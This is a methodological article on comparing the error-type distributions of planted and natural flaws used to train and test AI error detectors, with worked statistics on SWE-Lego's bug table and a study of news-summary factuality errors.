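# Comparing error-type frequencies between synthetic and natural flaws using shared taxonomies

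## Planted flaws, natural flaws and the steps of a comparison

A planted flaw, or synthetic flaw, is an error deliberately added to otherwise acceptable work, such as a summary, a program or a mathematical argument. The error may come from a person, a fixed rule or a language model. A natural flaw is an error that a person or a model makes while trying to do the task correctly. Researchers use planted flaws to train and test systems that find errors, on the assumption that skill with planted flaws carries over to natural ones. To probe that assumption, they can sort both sets of flaws with a shared taxonomy, meaning one list of error categories with one set of labelling rules. They then compare the two type distributions, which are the shares of each set's errors that fall in each category.

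Labelling planted flaws takes less work because whoever plants a flaw already knows where it is and what kind it is. Natural flaws come with no such record, so experts have to find them. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) built a test from the natural errors of two language models, and 14 expert annotators spent 90 hours on 900 responses. Kamoi and colleagues rejected artificial mistakes on the ground that they cannot test error detection in realistic settings. In *FormalRx* (2026), a project on translating mathematical statements into a language that computers can check, a language model planted errors from a taxonomy in about 17,000 correct translations and a second model checked the labels, which produced 52,521 labelled samples.

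### CriticGPT and the peer-review audit

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a well-documented early case, is a model of the GPT-4 family trained to critique Python code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Most of its training data came from a procedure called tampering, in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also had access to a critic model and were told to check that it missed each bug at least once in three tries.

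One reason for tampering was that a contractor who knows of a definite bug can say whether a critique caught it, whereas free-form criticism of unedited code may contain obscure claims that are hard to verify. Another was that many unedited answers contain no severe bug, so they teach a critic little.

The team then tested the critic on two sets, one of inserted bugs and one of natural errors, which were faults in ChatGPT's own code that an earlier rater had marked down and explained. On the natural set, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, so the training did carry over to some degree. But McAleese and colleagues compare the two sets only by severity and difficulty, not by type. They report that the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot, though selection favored easier natural bugs, since someone had already found every one of them.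 In their discussion of limitations, they concede that the distribution of inserted bugs is "quite different" from that of natural model errors, but they do not break down how. They add in an appendix that the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, the kind of harm a comparison of types could have predicted.

Recent work still relies on planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve automated reviewers of scientific papers on 357 errors that language models had planted in 30 recent preprints. The four types of error concern citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as a contradiction between abstract and body. Each type makes up about a quarter of the total because nearly every altered copy contains one error of each type. The team notes that its taxonomy may not follow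 the natural distribution of errors in papers.

This caveat affects the overall scores. On the astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code, running with detailed instructions, caught 91.1% of the numerical errors and 26.7% of the citation errors, for a total of 61.0%. If half of all natural errors were citation errors and the other types shared the rest equally, the agent would score about 50% with the same catch rate on each type.

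### The steps in order

A comparison by type runs as follows:

1. Draw both samples from comparable tasks.
2. Fix the unit to count: the single error, the step of an argument, or the whole output.
3. Write the taxonomy, with rules for borderline cases.
4. Mix the two sets and hide where each item came from.
5. Have at least two annotators label the mixture.
6. Compute each category's share in each set.
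7. Measure the gap between the two type distributions.
8. Compare that gap with a baseline.

Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, come close to this recipe. Their natural errors come from undergraduates in an introductory programming course, and their synthetic ones come from Claude Sonnet 4, which they told to write plausible student code containing exactly one logical error. They sampled six submissions of each kind for each of 37 exercises, so the tasks match.

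Matching matters because the task affects which errors occur, even when none are planted. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) classifies the errors that models naturally make on coding tasks. On a benchmark of purpose-built exercises, 71.8% of the errors were failed assertions, where a test checks a condition and finds it false. On real software projects, the prominent errors were different, such as code that tries to access an attribute an object does not have. Anyone who compared bugs planted in exercises with natural bugs from real projects would also measure this difference, and might wrongly attribute it to the planting. A comparison should also name the source of the natural errors, because error rates can differ between models. When Kamoi and colleagues asked two models to write mathematical word problems with solutions, 25.0% of GPT-4's responses contained faulty reasoning, compared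 with 51.2% of Llama 2 70B's.

### What to count

Those percentages count responses, and one response can contain several kinds of error, so they do not add up to a distribution of error types. Counting individual errors gives such a distribution, but someone must then decide when two complaints concern the same error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited the natural errors of three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. They report 618 verified findings in 565 notes, but several search passes could flag the same mistake. When a model grouped findings that one correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. Counting distinct errors instead of findings also changes the ranking of types. Allergy and medication failures lead by findings, with 111 to 93 for invented patient identities, but invented identities are slightly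 ahead by distinct errors, at about 49 to 47.

Reasoning raises a similar problem. If the third step of a proof is wrong and five later steps inherit the mistake, an annotator could record one error or six. This problem is often not visible in planted sets, which contain one flaw per output by design, but natural errors occur in clusters. Keramati and colleagues dealt with this by labelling only the primary fault in each submission, which gives shares that add up to 100% but discards the student's other errors.

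### Kinds of error, and the trouble with omissions

Taxonomies differ a good deal, but four kinds of error recur in one form or another. These examples are invented:

- **Reasoning slip:** "All the firm's vans are white. This van is white, so it belongs to the firm."
- **Factual error:** A biography dates the first moon landing to 1968. It took place in 1969.
- **Code bug:** A loop that should add up twelve monthly totals stops after eleven.
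- **Omission:** A clinical note prescribes penicillin and leaves out the allergy that the patient mentioned.

The loop could also count as a reasoning slip, which is why a taxonomy needs boundary rules. *FormalRx* ranks its categories and assigns each error to the highest-ranking one that fits. Keramati and colleagues wrote rules to separate neighbouring categories, such as faults at the edge of a range and faults in a logical condition. They also kept an "Other" category for errors that fit no named type.

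Omissions are the hardest flaws to count because they leave no text for an annotator to underline, as when a note fails to mention an allergy. Counting them requires a list of what the output should have contained, and the count depends largely on how that list is divided. A missing sentence about three drugs counts as one omission or three, depending on whether the list has one entry for the sentence or one for each drug. Omissions are also hard to plant. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) built test cases by deleting facts from clinical notes. Of 1,791 facts located in the notes, 574 appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the paper's checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

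The same team asked AI judges to score each flawed note and its clean version. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where chance is 50%. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models detect omissions poorly even in an easier setting, where they see the original and the shortened text side by side. It tests only plain deletions, not subtler gaps such as a missing step of reasoning.

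Planted omissions are all on record, but natural omissions are counted only if somebody notices them, so natural errors can seem to include few omissions when they include many. The risk is probably greatest when a model does the labelling, since physicians in a study cited by Fox and colleagues caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. Published audits of AI scribes disagree widely on how common omissions are. In *One note in three*, omissions make up 23.1% of findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in other audits. Yet the one earlier study that counted notes found omissions in 18% of them, close to the 15.4% in *One note in three*. Products and reviewing standards also differ across these audits, so the choice between counting errors and counting notes cannot explain all of the disagreement.

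### Labelling and measuring

Researchers have to judge planted and natural flaws by the same standard, because the standard can greatly change the count. Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, and it upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. If researchers accept every planted flaw as an error by definition but hold natural ones to a strict test, they create a difference between the two sets before labelling starts.

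Hiding each item's origin and withholding the answer key also serve this purpose. In the peer-review audit, three AI judges agreed closely on whether a review had caught a listed planted error (pairwise correlations of 0.90 to 0.93). They agreed much less on whether a general complaint about an unaltered paper was justified, a judgment they made without a key (0.32 to 0.58). McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors agreed more when they had a description of the bug. If annotators see a key for planted flaws but have none for natural flaws, their labels will be noisier for the natural flaws.

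Keramati and colleagues removed from their submissions any signs of where each one came from. Two annotators labelled a pilot of 43 items together, then split the remaining 401, so only one person labelled each of those. The main set therefore has no measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. This is the weakest point of an otherwise careful design, because nobody can tell how much of the measured difference comes from the annotators.

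The difference is large. Faulty conditions account for 24.9% of the students' errors and 46.4% of the model's, while "Other" accounts for 28.3% and 7.1%. Some of this follows from the instructions, since the model had to produce exactly one error while students could make several, and submissions with several faults often landed in "Other". A statistic such as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, condenses the whole table into one number. At a minimum, that number should be compared with the gap that sampling alone would produce if both sets came from the same distribution. The distance between two natural sets, say from two models or two classes of students, is also a useful baseline, because planted flaws are unlikely to resemble natural ones more closely than natural ones resemble each other.

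### Three separate questions

"Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*Do the same types occur in both sets?* If a category is empty in the synthetic set, planting may never produce that type, or the sample may have missed it by chance. A type that makes up 1% of errors has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100.

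*Do the types occur equally often?* Two sets can cover every category and still differ greatly in their shares. Judging items one at a time will not reveal this. The annotators in the Java study took 83.7% of the model's submissions for student work, and the authors call the generated errors "functionally indistinguishable" from authentic ones, although the shares in their own table are far apart. (They do not report how often annotators recognised real student work as such, so part of the 83.7% may be a habit of answering "human".)

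Type frequencies cannot show whether errors of the same type are alike. Off-by-one errors might make up 20% of both a planted set and a natural set, but the planted ones could be in ten-line functions while the natural ones depend on code in three different files. An error-finder could then do well on one set and badly on the other.

Evidence on this last question is mostly indirect. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, planted faults in OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, using one rule-based tool and two language models they had trained on real bugs. In 20 functions of OpenStack's computing service that all three had altered, the rule-based tool caused one crash at start-up, against six and five for the models. It caused seven silent failures, where the system reports success but the result is unusable, against two and four. All of these faults are planted,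 the numbers are small, and the comparison holds the function constant but not the type of fault. Still, a category that covers only the change to the code does not describe what the fault does when the program runs, and De Rosa and colleagues consider a fault's location, trigger conditions and failure behaviour part of what makes it representative.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 mathematics exam answers from real high-school students and 224 solutions to the same problems from models imitating students. The grading model Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert's mark by two points or more on 28.7% of the real answers and 12.8% of the imitations. The models' errors also clustered more tightly than the students' when mapped by meaning. Nobody planted errors in these solutions, so the result concerns imitation of students in general. But it shows that a grader can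 agree with an expert much more often on model-written work than on the human work that the imitations are meant to represent.

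## Measuring the gap, worked through on repository bugs

One published table is enough to demonstrate every statistic needed for a comparison by type. It covers a collection of 32,119 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects that Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled in *SWE-Lego* to train coding agents. In 18,409 of the tasks, the flaws are natural, meaning that human programmers made them. Each of these tasks comes from a GitHub pull request, a proposed fix that the project accepted.

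The other 13,710 tasks contain synthetic bugs, which Tao and colleagues made in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote a piece of code after seeing only its header and a short description of its purpose. This is a borderline case of planting, since the model may simply have made a mistake. In the other, a program made random changes to the structure of the code, such as deleting a condition or swapping an operator. Fixing a synthetic bug takes changes to 1.0 file and 18.8 lines on average, compared with 3.7 files and 138 lines for a real one.

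Claude Sonnet 4 then sorted both sets into the same ten categories, following a method from BugPilot, an earlier project. Tao and colleagues don't report that a second annotator checked its labels. The shares sum to 100% in each set, so each bug seems to have received one label. Using a single label probably discards more information about the real bugs than about the synthetic ones, because a real fix spread over several files may repair several faults.

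Tao and colleagues give only the two columns of percentages. The other two columns, and all the statistics derived from the table below, are new calculations.

| Category | Real (%) | Synthetic (%) | Difference (points) | Contribution to JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic or conditional bug | 29.9 | 49.4 | +19.5 | 0.017 |
| API or signature mismatch | 26.6 | 12.8 | −13.8 | 0.018 |
| Input validation or boundary error | 16.1 | 5.9 | −10.2 | 0.018 |
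| Missing import, symbol or attribute | 8.3 | 19.3 | +11.0 | 0.016 |
| Protocol or specification error | 7.2 | 1.4 | −5.8 | 0.015 |
| State, bookkeeping or caching bug | 6.4 | 2.6 | −3.8 | 0.006 |
| Constructor or inheritance break | 2.5 | 7.5 | +5.0 | 0.009 |
| File or resource handling bug | 1.9 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.002 |
| Copying or mutability bug | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.001 |
| Security or data leak | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.001 |

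A signature mismatch occurs when code calls a function in a way the function does not accept, for example with too many arguments.

It is less clear how many bugs the percentages are based on. The caption refers to training data, which could mean all 18,409 real and 13,710 synthetic tasks. But the agents learn from recorded attempts at these tasks, and only 5,010 real and 9,100 synthetic attempts were fully successful. The team, which goes by LegoX on the sharing platform Hugging Face, publicly released about 18,000 real and 11,500 synthetic rows. This uncertainty affects significance tests and margins of error, but not measures of distance, which need only the shares.

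### Total variation distance

The absolute differences in the table add up to 71.0 points. Total variation distance is half of that, 35.5 points, or 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Total variation always equals the gap in the combined share of the categories that one set over-represents, so it can be computed from those categories alone. Only logic bugs, missing imports and broken constructors are more common among the synthetic bugs. Together they make up 76.2% of the synthetic set and 40.7% of the real one, and the difference is again 35.5 points.

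The distance determines how well someone could guess whether a bug is real or synthetic from its category alone. In a mix with equal numbers of each, the best strategy is to call the three categories over-represented among synthetic bugs synthetic and the rest real. This is right 67.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The distance also limits how much the mix of types can distort a test score. If an agent fixes the same proportion of bugs within each category in both sets, its overall success rates on the two sets can differ by at most 35.5 points. The difference is that large only if the agent fixes every bug in the three over-represented categories and none of the others, or the other way round. Differences within a category, such as the size of the fix, can push the scores further apart.

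### KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL divergence compares shares by their ratio instead of their difference. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which each category contributes p × log(p/q), where p is its share in the first distribution and q its share in the second. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. With the real bugs as the first distribution, signature mismatches contribute 0.266 × log₂(0.266/0.128), or 0.281 bits. Logic bugs contribute −0.217 bits because they are rarer in the real set. All ten categories add up to 0.454 bits.

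One way to read this figure is that someone who designed the most compact encoding of bug categories from the synthetic shares, then used it to record the real bugs, would use 0.454 more bits per bug than necessary. With the synthetic bugs first, the divergence is 0.409 bits. The two values are close here because no category is empty, which isn't true of the chatbot errors discussed in a later section.

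The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the choice of direction. It first averages the two distributions, which gives logic bugs, for example, a share of 39.65%. It then takes the KL divergence of each set from that average and averages the two results. For SWE-Lego, the result is 0.103 bits. With natural logarithms it is 0.072, so a report that omits the base is hard to compare with others. Some software returns the square root, here 0.322, which is called the Jensen-Shannon distance and is easily confused with the divergence.

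In base 2, the divergence runs from 0 to 1. If a bug is drawn from an equal mixture of real and synthetic bugs, learning which kind it is takes one bit of information, and its category provides 0.103 of that bit on average. The divergence and total variation use different scales, so 0.103 does not indicate a smaller gap than the total variation of 0.355 calculated from the same table.

The categories that contribute most also differ between the two measures. Logic bugs account for 27% of the total variation, more than any other type. In the Jensen-Shannon divergence, five categories contribute between 15% and 17% each, including logic bugs and protocol errors. Protocol errors contribute that much, even though their share differs by only 5.8 points, because they are about five times as common in the real set. Differences in share show where most of the misplaced bugs are, but ratios are better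 for finding types that are nearly absent from the planted set.

When the two sets differ in size, it is unclear whether each should count for half of the average. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, weight each set by how much data it contains. With SWE-Lego's full task counts, this weighting changes the result only from 0.103 to 0.101 bits.

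### Chi-square tests, and why a p-value is not a size

A distance describes the gap in the data, while a significance test assesses whether chance could have produced a gap that large if there were no real difference. The usual test for counts in categories is Pearson's chi-square test, which has two versions.

The goodness-of-fit version compares one sample with a distribution that it treats as exactly known. If the real shares applied to the synthetic set, 4,099 of the 13,710 synthetic bugs would be logic bugs. The actual count, inferred from the table, is about 6,773. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the expected count, which gives 1,744 for logic bugs. The sum over all ten categories is about 8,097. If the synthetic bugs followed the real shares, this sum would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time.

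But the real shares are also estimates, from a sample of programmers' bugs. The two-sample test allows for this by pooling both sets, calculating the count each would have in each category if both followed the pooled shares, and adding up the squared discrepancies in the same way. The statistic falls to about 4,284, with the same threshold of 16.9. This test is right for most comparisons of planted and natural flaws, since hardly anyone knows the true distribution of natural errors. Goodness-of-fit suits cases where the reference is fixed by design, such as a generator that must match target frequencies.

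Both statistics grow in proportion to the amount of data. The next table keeps SWE-Lego's shares fixed and changes only the number of bugs. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Bugs (real / synthetic) | Total variation | Two-sample chi-square | p-value | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,409 / 13,710 | 0.355 | 4,284 | effectively 0 | 0.37 |
| 5,010 / 9,100 | 0.355 | 1,885 | effectively 0 | 0.37 |
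| 100 / 100 | 0.355 | 27.7 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 20 / 20 | 0.355 | 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

With 20 bugs in each set, the same gap is not statistically significant. Actual samples would vary around these shares, and by the usual approximation a test with 20 bugs per set would detect a true gap of this size only about three times in ten. A result of "no significant difference" from a small study is therefore poor evidence that planted flaws resemble natural ones.

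Large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a negligible gap can be statistically significant. If a synthetic set of 13,710 bugs matched the real shares except that two percentage points had moved from signature mismatches to logic bugs, total variation would be 0.02. Few people would care about a gap that small, but the chi-square statistic would be about 22.4 and the p-value below 0.01.

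Cramér's V turns the chi-square statistic into an effect size. With two sets, V is the square root of the ratio of chi-square to the total number of bugs. It ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no category in common. For SWE-Lego, V is 0.37, whichever count is correct.

V depends on how evenly the data divide between the two sets, which is a weakness in this kind of study because natural errors are often scarce and planted ones easy to produce. If the 13,710 synthetic bugs were compared with only 100 real ones, with the same shares as before, V would drop to about 0.08 while total variation stayed at 0.355. A reader who saw only V would conclude that the gap was small, so it is safer to report total variation beside it, with the sizes of both sets.

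### The noise floor

Total variation can't be negative, so random differences between samples don't cancel out, and even two samples from the same source will almost always show some distance. The average of this spurious distance is the noise floor.

It is easiest to derive for one sample of n errors and a known distribution. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, do so for survey answers, and the argument carries over to error types. Take a category with true share q. Its share in the sample will typically miss q by a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)/n). For a bell-shaped distribution, the average miss, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard deviations. Total variation halves the sum of these misses, which leaves:

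**expected total variation ≈ 0.4 × the sum over categories of √(q(1−q)/n)**

The misses in different categories are dependent, since a surplus in one means a shortage elsewhere, but the average of their sum still equals the sum of their averages.

For example, signature mismatches make up 26.6% of real bugs. In a sample of 100 bugs, their share has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points and differs from 26.6% by 3.5 points on average. Half of that difference, about 1.8 points, counts toward the total. Adding up these halves for all ten categories gives a floor of 0.099, which a sample of 400 bugs would halve.

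When both sets are samples, 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ replaces 1/n. SWE-Lego's floor is 0.011 on the full task counts and 0.017 on the counts of successful attempts. The measured 0.355 is at least 20 times both floors, so sampling alone cannot explain it. With 100 bugs per set the floor would be 0.14, and with 20 it would be 0.31, nearly as large as the measured gap.

The formula is a good approximation. Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked it by splitting groups of real survey respondents into random halves and measuring the distance between the halves. The observed distances were 1% to 2% above the formula's predictions. In simulations, the formula was within 4% of the exact answer for samples as small as 20.

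The sum has one term per category, so a finer taxonomy raises the floor. The floor rises fastest when all categories are equally common, in proportion to the square root of one less than the number of categories. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss*, give this as the worst case for large samples. Two samples of 100 errors from the same distribution over ten equally common categories would be about 0.17 apart on average. With 40 equally common categories they would be about 0.35 apart, as far as SWE-Lego's real bugs are from its synthetic ones. Distances measured with different taxonomies are therefore not directly comparable, even if the samples are equally large. Merging categories lowers the floor but can also hide real differences, as a later case about student programmers shows.

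Subtracting the floor from the measured distance would be a mistake for SWE-Lego, though a harmless one. Noise inflates total variation mainly where the true difference is so small that chance can reverse its sign. On the full task counts, even the smallest difference in the table, 0.3 points for security leaks, is about five times its standard error, assuming independent bugs. So there is almost nothing to subtract, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos warn that the subtraction overcorrects when the true gap is large.

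When the gap is small, some correction is essential. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a fast image generator keeps the habits of the slower one it replaces, such as the colors it gives to cars when the prompt does not specify one. In simulations with identical distributions and 64 images per side, raw total variation averaged 0.197, and taking it at face value would have produced a false alarm 98% of the time. Subtracting an estimated floor reduced the average to 0.008, but the margins of error were still wrong and the false alarm rate was 56%.

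A method called signed cross-fitting brought the rate down to 5.2%, close to the intended 5%. It splits the data in half and uses one half only to decide which set each category is more common in. It then measures the differences on the other half with those directions fixed, swaps the halves and averages the results. Noise in the second half can shrink the measured gap as well as inflate it, so most of the upward bias disappears.

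### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test on SWE-Lego would avoid the bell-curve approximation. It would pool and shuffle all 32,119 category labels, assign 18,409 to a "real" group and 13,710 to a "synthetic" group, and measure the total variation distance between the groups. Any difference between them is due to chance, because shuffling breaks the link between a bug's category and its origin. The average distance over several thousand shuffles estimates the noise floor. The p-value is the proportion of distances at least as large as the one observed in the unshuffled data, with that observed distance included in the count.

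That last convention sets a minimum p-value, which *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) gives as 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, for 5,000 shuffles. A p-value at this minimum means that no shuffle matched the observed gap, and more shuffles would lower it. Like the p-value of a chi-square test, it doesn't measure the size of the gap. The advantage of shuffling is that it works with any distance measure and remains reliable when some categories are nearly empty, which makes the chi-square approximation inaccurate.

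While the permutation test simulates what would happen if there were no gap, the bootstrap estimates how precisely the gap has been measured. It draws a new sample of 18,409 from the real bugs, with replacement, so some bugs appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the synthetic bugs, recomputes the distance and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting distances form an interval.

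For SWE-Lego, the standard margin of error for a difference between two percentages predicts the interval the bootstrap would give if all the bugs were independent. It applies because the sign of every difference in the table is secure on the full task counts, which makes total variation just the difference between 76.2% and 40.7%. The interval runs from 0.345 to 0.365 on those counts and from about 0.34 to 0.37 on the smaller counts of successful attempts. Both intervals are narrow enough that the gap is about the same size at either end.

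The bootstrap is less reliable near zero, because resampling adds more noise to a measure that noise can only push upwards. This is one reason subtracting a floor did not fix the intervals of Yin and colleagues.

### Errors that come in clusters

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent, but natural errors often are not. A model that misreads a question may make the same kind of mistake five times in one answer, and an analyst learns little more about the overall distribution from those five errors than from one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes for test scores: a cluster counts as a single observation if its results always agree, and clustering makes no difference if they are unrelated.

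A formula from survey research, given in *GYROval* (2026), covers the cases in between. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Suppose a study collects 1,000 natural errors, ten from each of 100 outputs, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 errors are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. With SWE-Lego's real shares, the noise floor against a known distribution would rise from 0.031 to 0.074.

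SWE-Lego has one label per task, but its tasks cluster by project. Many synthetic bugs are in the same version of the same codebase, and a project that mostly handles files will not produce the same bugs as a mathematics library. If both sets were spread evenly over all 3,251 projects in the collection and ρ were 0.2, the margin of error would grow from about 0.010 to 0.013, which is still negligible beside 0.355.

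The usual solution is to resample or shuffle whole clusters. A bootstrap draws whole outputs or projects with all their errors, and a permutation test moves all of an output's errors together. If the same projects supply both real and synthetic bugs, shuffling within each project can keep differences between projects from being mistaken for an effect of planting.

This needs a reasonable number of clusters. According to *GYROval*, statisticians often ask for at least 50, and with 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares the simulated shopping choices of language models with those of people, resamples whole experimental conditions but has only 12 of them. For one model, GPT-5.2, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence in brand choice is 0.075, with an interval from 0.029 to 0.134. That interval is already wide, and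 with so few clusters the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

All the synthetic bugs in SWE-Lego come from two techniques, and no resampling can account for this clustering. Random edits that delete conditions and swap operators seem likely to produce logic bugs, so a different balance between the techniques, or a third one, might well change the shares by much more than 0.013. The interval describes how well the data measure the gap for these two techniques as Tao and colleagues used them, not for synthetic bugs in general.

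### A gap that the authors welcome

Tao and colleagues calculate none of these statistics, but they notice the difference and regard it as an advantage, which they call "significant complementarity". In their reading, real bugs concentrate where code meets the outside world, such as in interfaces, input checks and protocols, whereas synthetic bugs concentrate in internal logic and structure. Adding synthetic bugs supplies structural defects that are rare in the real data, which they think restores a balance.

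A gap of 0.355 would be a serious defect in a test set meant to stand in for natural bugs, because half of the score would depend on logic bugs, which make up less than a third of the real cases. It matters less in a training set, which doesn't need to be representative, and some extra practice on rare types might help. Pooling the synthetic and natural bugs also reduces the gap, to 0.15 for the combined set of 32,119 tasks. Synthetic bugs are the majority among the successful attempts, where the gap would be about 0.23 if each source has the same shares of error types as in the full set.

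Agents fixed more real issues on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, as Tao and colleagues added more synthetic bugs per project. This is the evidence that the mixture of bug types helps, but those agents also had more training data. The synthetic tasks were easier and yielded 9,100 successful attempts from 13,710 tasks, while the real ones yielded 5,010 from 18,409. More data would probably have helped even if the synthetic bugs had matched the real distribution. To show that the difference in types helped, one would have to train two agents on equal numbers of synthetic bugs of similar difficulty, one with the shares in the table and one with the real shares, and compare their results.

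## Errors in news summaries: synthetic corruptions against real model output

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, made one of the first direct comparisons of planted and natural flaws, using news summaries. They sorted both kinds of error into one taxonomy, then measured how well detectors trained on planted errors found natural ones. The natural errors all come from older models. The newest one they examined closely, BART, dates from 2019, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's summarizers.

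The study covers two collections of English-language news. XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as a summary of the rest. CNN/DailyMail has human-written summaries that run to several sentences and share much of their wording with the articles.

### Two ways of planting errors

The rule-based generator comes from earlier work by Kryściński and colleagues. It starts from a reference summary, such as "Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version", and can swap an entity ("iPad" becomes "iPhone"), a number ("3.0" becomes "10") or a pronoun ("its" becomes "her"). It can also insert a "not" or add noise, such as a repeated word.

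The other generator is a paraphrasing model, which produces a ranked list of rewordings of a reference summary. Goyal and Durrett kept the tenth-best, assuming that lower-ranked versions are more likely to contain mistakes, and counted new information in it as an error. They hoped that a text generator's mistakes would be closer to a summarizer's than mechanical swaps are. Like the code that a model rewrote for SWE-Lego, these rewordings are a borderline case of planting.

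Both generators treat the reference summary as correct, an assumption that causes trouble on XSum.

### Misread or invented

The taxonomy has three main types of error. Entity errors concern names, quantities and dates. Event errors are wrong claims about what happened or who did it. Noun-phrase errors concern other descriptions, such as an adjective attached to the wrong thing. Each type is either intrinsic, meaning the summarizer misread or mixed up information in the article, or extrinsic, meaning it added information the article does not contain. Ungrammatical, repetitive or garbled text goes in an "other" class that is not split this way, which makes seven categories in all.

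The paper illustrates them with an article about Apple, which had offered refunds to Australian customers who felt misled about the new iPad's 4G capabilities. At a court hearing, Apple's lawyer, Paul Anastassiou, said that the company had never claimed the tablet would work fully on a network run by the phone company Telstra. A summary that mentions "Paul Telstra" contains an intrinsic entity error, because it fuses two names from the article. One in which the lawyer "never claimed" something has an intrinsic event error, since it was the company that had made no such claim. If a summary has someone holding a press conference, the event error is extrinsic, because the article mentions no press conference. (One of the example summaries is BART's own, and Goyal and Durrett wrote the others.)

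The same planted edit can be intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on the article. Replacing "iPad" with "iPhone" is an intrinsic error if the article also mentions an iPhone and an extrinsic error if it does not. A generator that always takes the replacement from the article therefore cannot produce extrinsic entity errors.

### Samples, units and agreement

The natural sample for XSum consists of 100 summaries by BART. The CNN/DailyMail sample comes from a collection by Kryściński and colleagues, and the paper describes it as 50 summaries "across 10 different models". This probably means 50 articles with ten summaries each, but it could mean 50 summaries in total. Only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries contained errors, which would be about 70 flawed summaries under the first reading and seven under the second. With only seven, a single summary would shift a type's share by 14 percentage points.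 The paper does not report how many planted errors the pair labelled.

The main chart shows the fraction of examples in each set that contain a given error type, not each type's share of all errors. These fractions need not add up to 100%, so computing total variation distance or the other measures applied to SWE-Lego would require relabelling the data error by error.

Goyal and Durrett did the labelling themselves, and both labelled a shared set of 50 summaries. They agreed on which passages were errors 74% of the time. When both had marked the same passage, they chose the same category 84% of the time. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and the second covers only errors that both noticed, which were probably the clearer ones. They disagreed more about which passages were errors than about how to classify them, a problem that mostly affects the natural sets.

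### Two natural sets with different errors

On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic and 40% intrinsic, probably because of the training data. XSum's reference summaries are the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues had estimated that 75% of these summaries were noisy or non-factual, and a model trained to imitate them learns to add unsupported facts. Goyal and Durrett found evidence for this when they trained BART to ignore words in the reference summaries that a detector had flagged as unsupported. Human raters gave the new model's summaries an average factuality score of 46.5%, up from 37.4%.

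The errors on CNN/DailyMail were mostly intrinsic and concerned events. They tended to arise when a model shortened a sentence or fused two. For example, one model wrote that two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

Neither generator reproduced either pattern. The rule-based one created some intrinsic event errors, but almost all of them came from pronoun swaps. The same category can therefore include a summary with "her" in place of "its" and the one about the Delaware boys. A detector could catch the first error from grammar alone but would have to check the second against the article.

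The two natural sets also differ from each other. The paper calls extrinsic errors rare on CNN/DailyMail but gives no exact figure. If they made up 10% of the errors there, their share would differ by 50 points between the two sets, so the total variation distance would be at least 0.5. That is larger than the 0.355 between real and synthetic bugs in SWE-Lego. A generator therefore had no single natural distribution to match, and planted errors that fitted one news source well would have been wrong for the other.

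### From the mismatch to detector performance

Goyal and Durrett trained three detector designs on each kind of data. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the three designs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on flawed summaries and the accuracy on correct ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Training data | New synthetic errors (%) | Real CNN/DailyMail errors (%) | Real XSum errors (%) |
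|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based errors | 94–96 | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91–98 | 64–72 | 52–54 |
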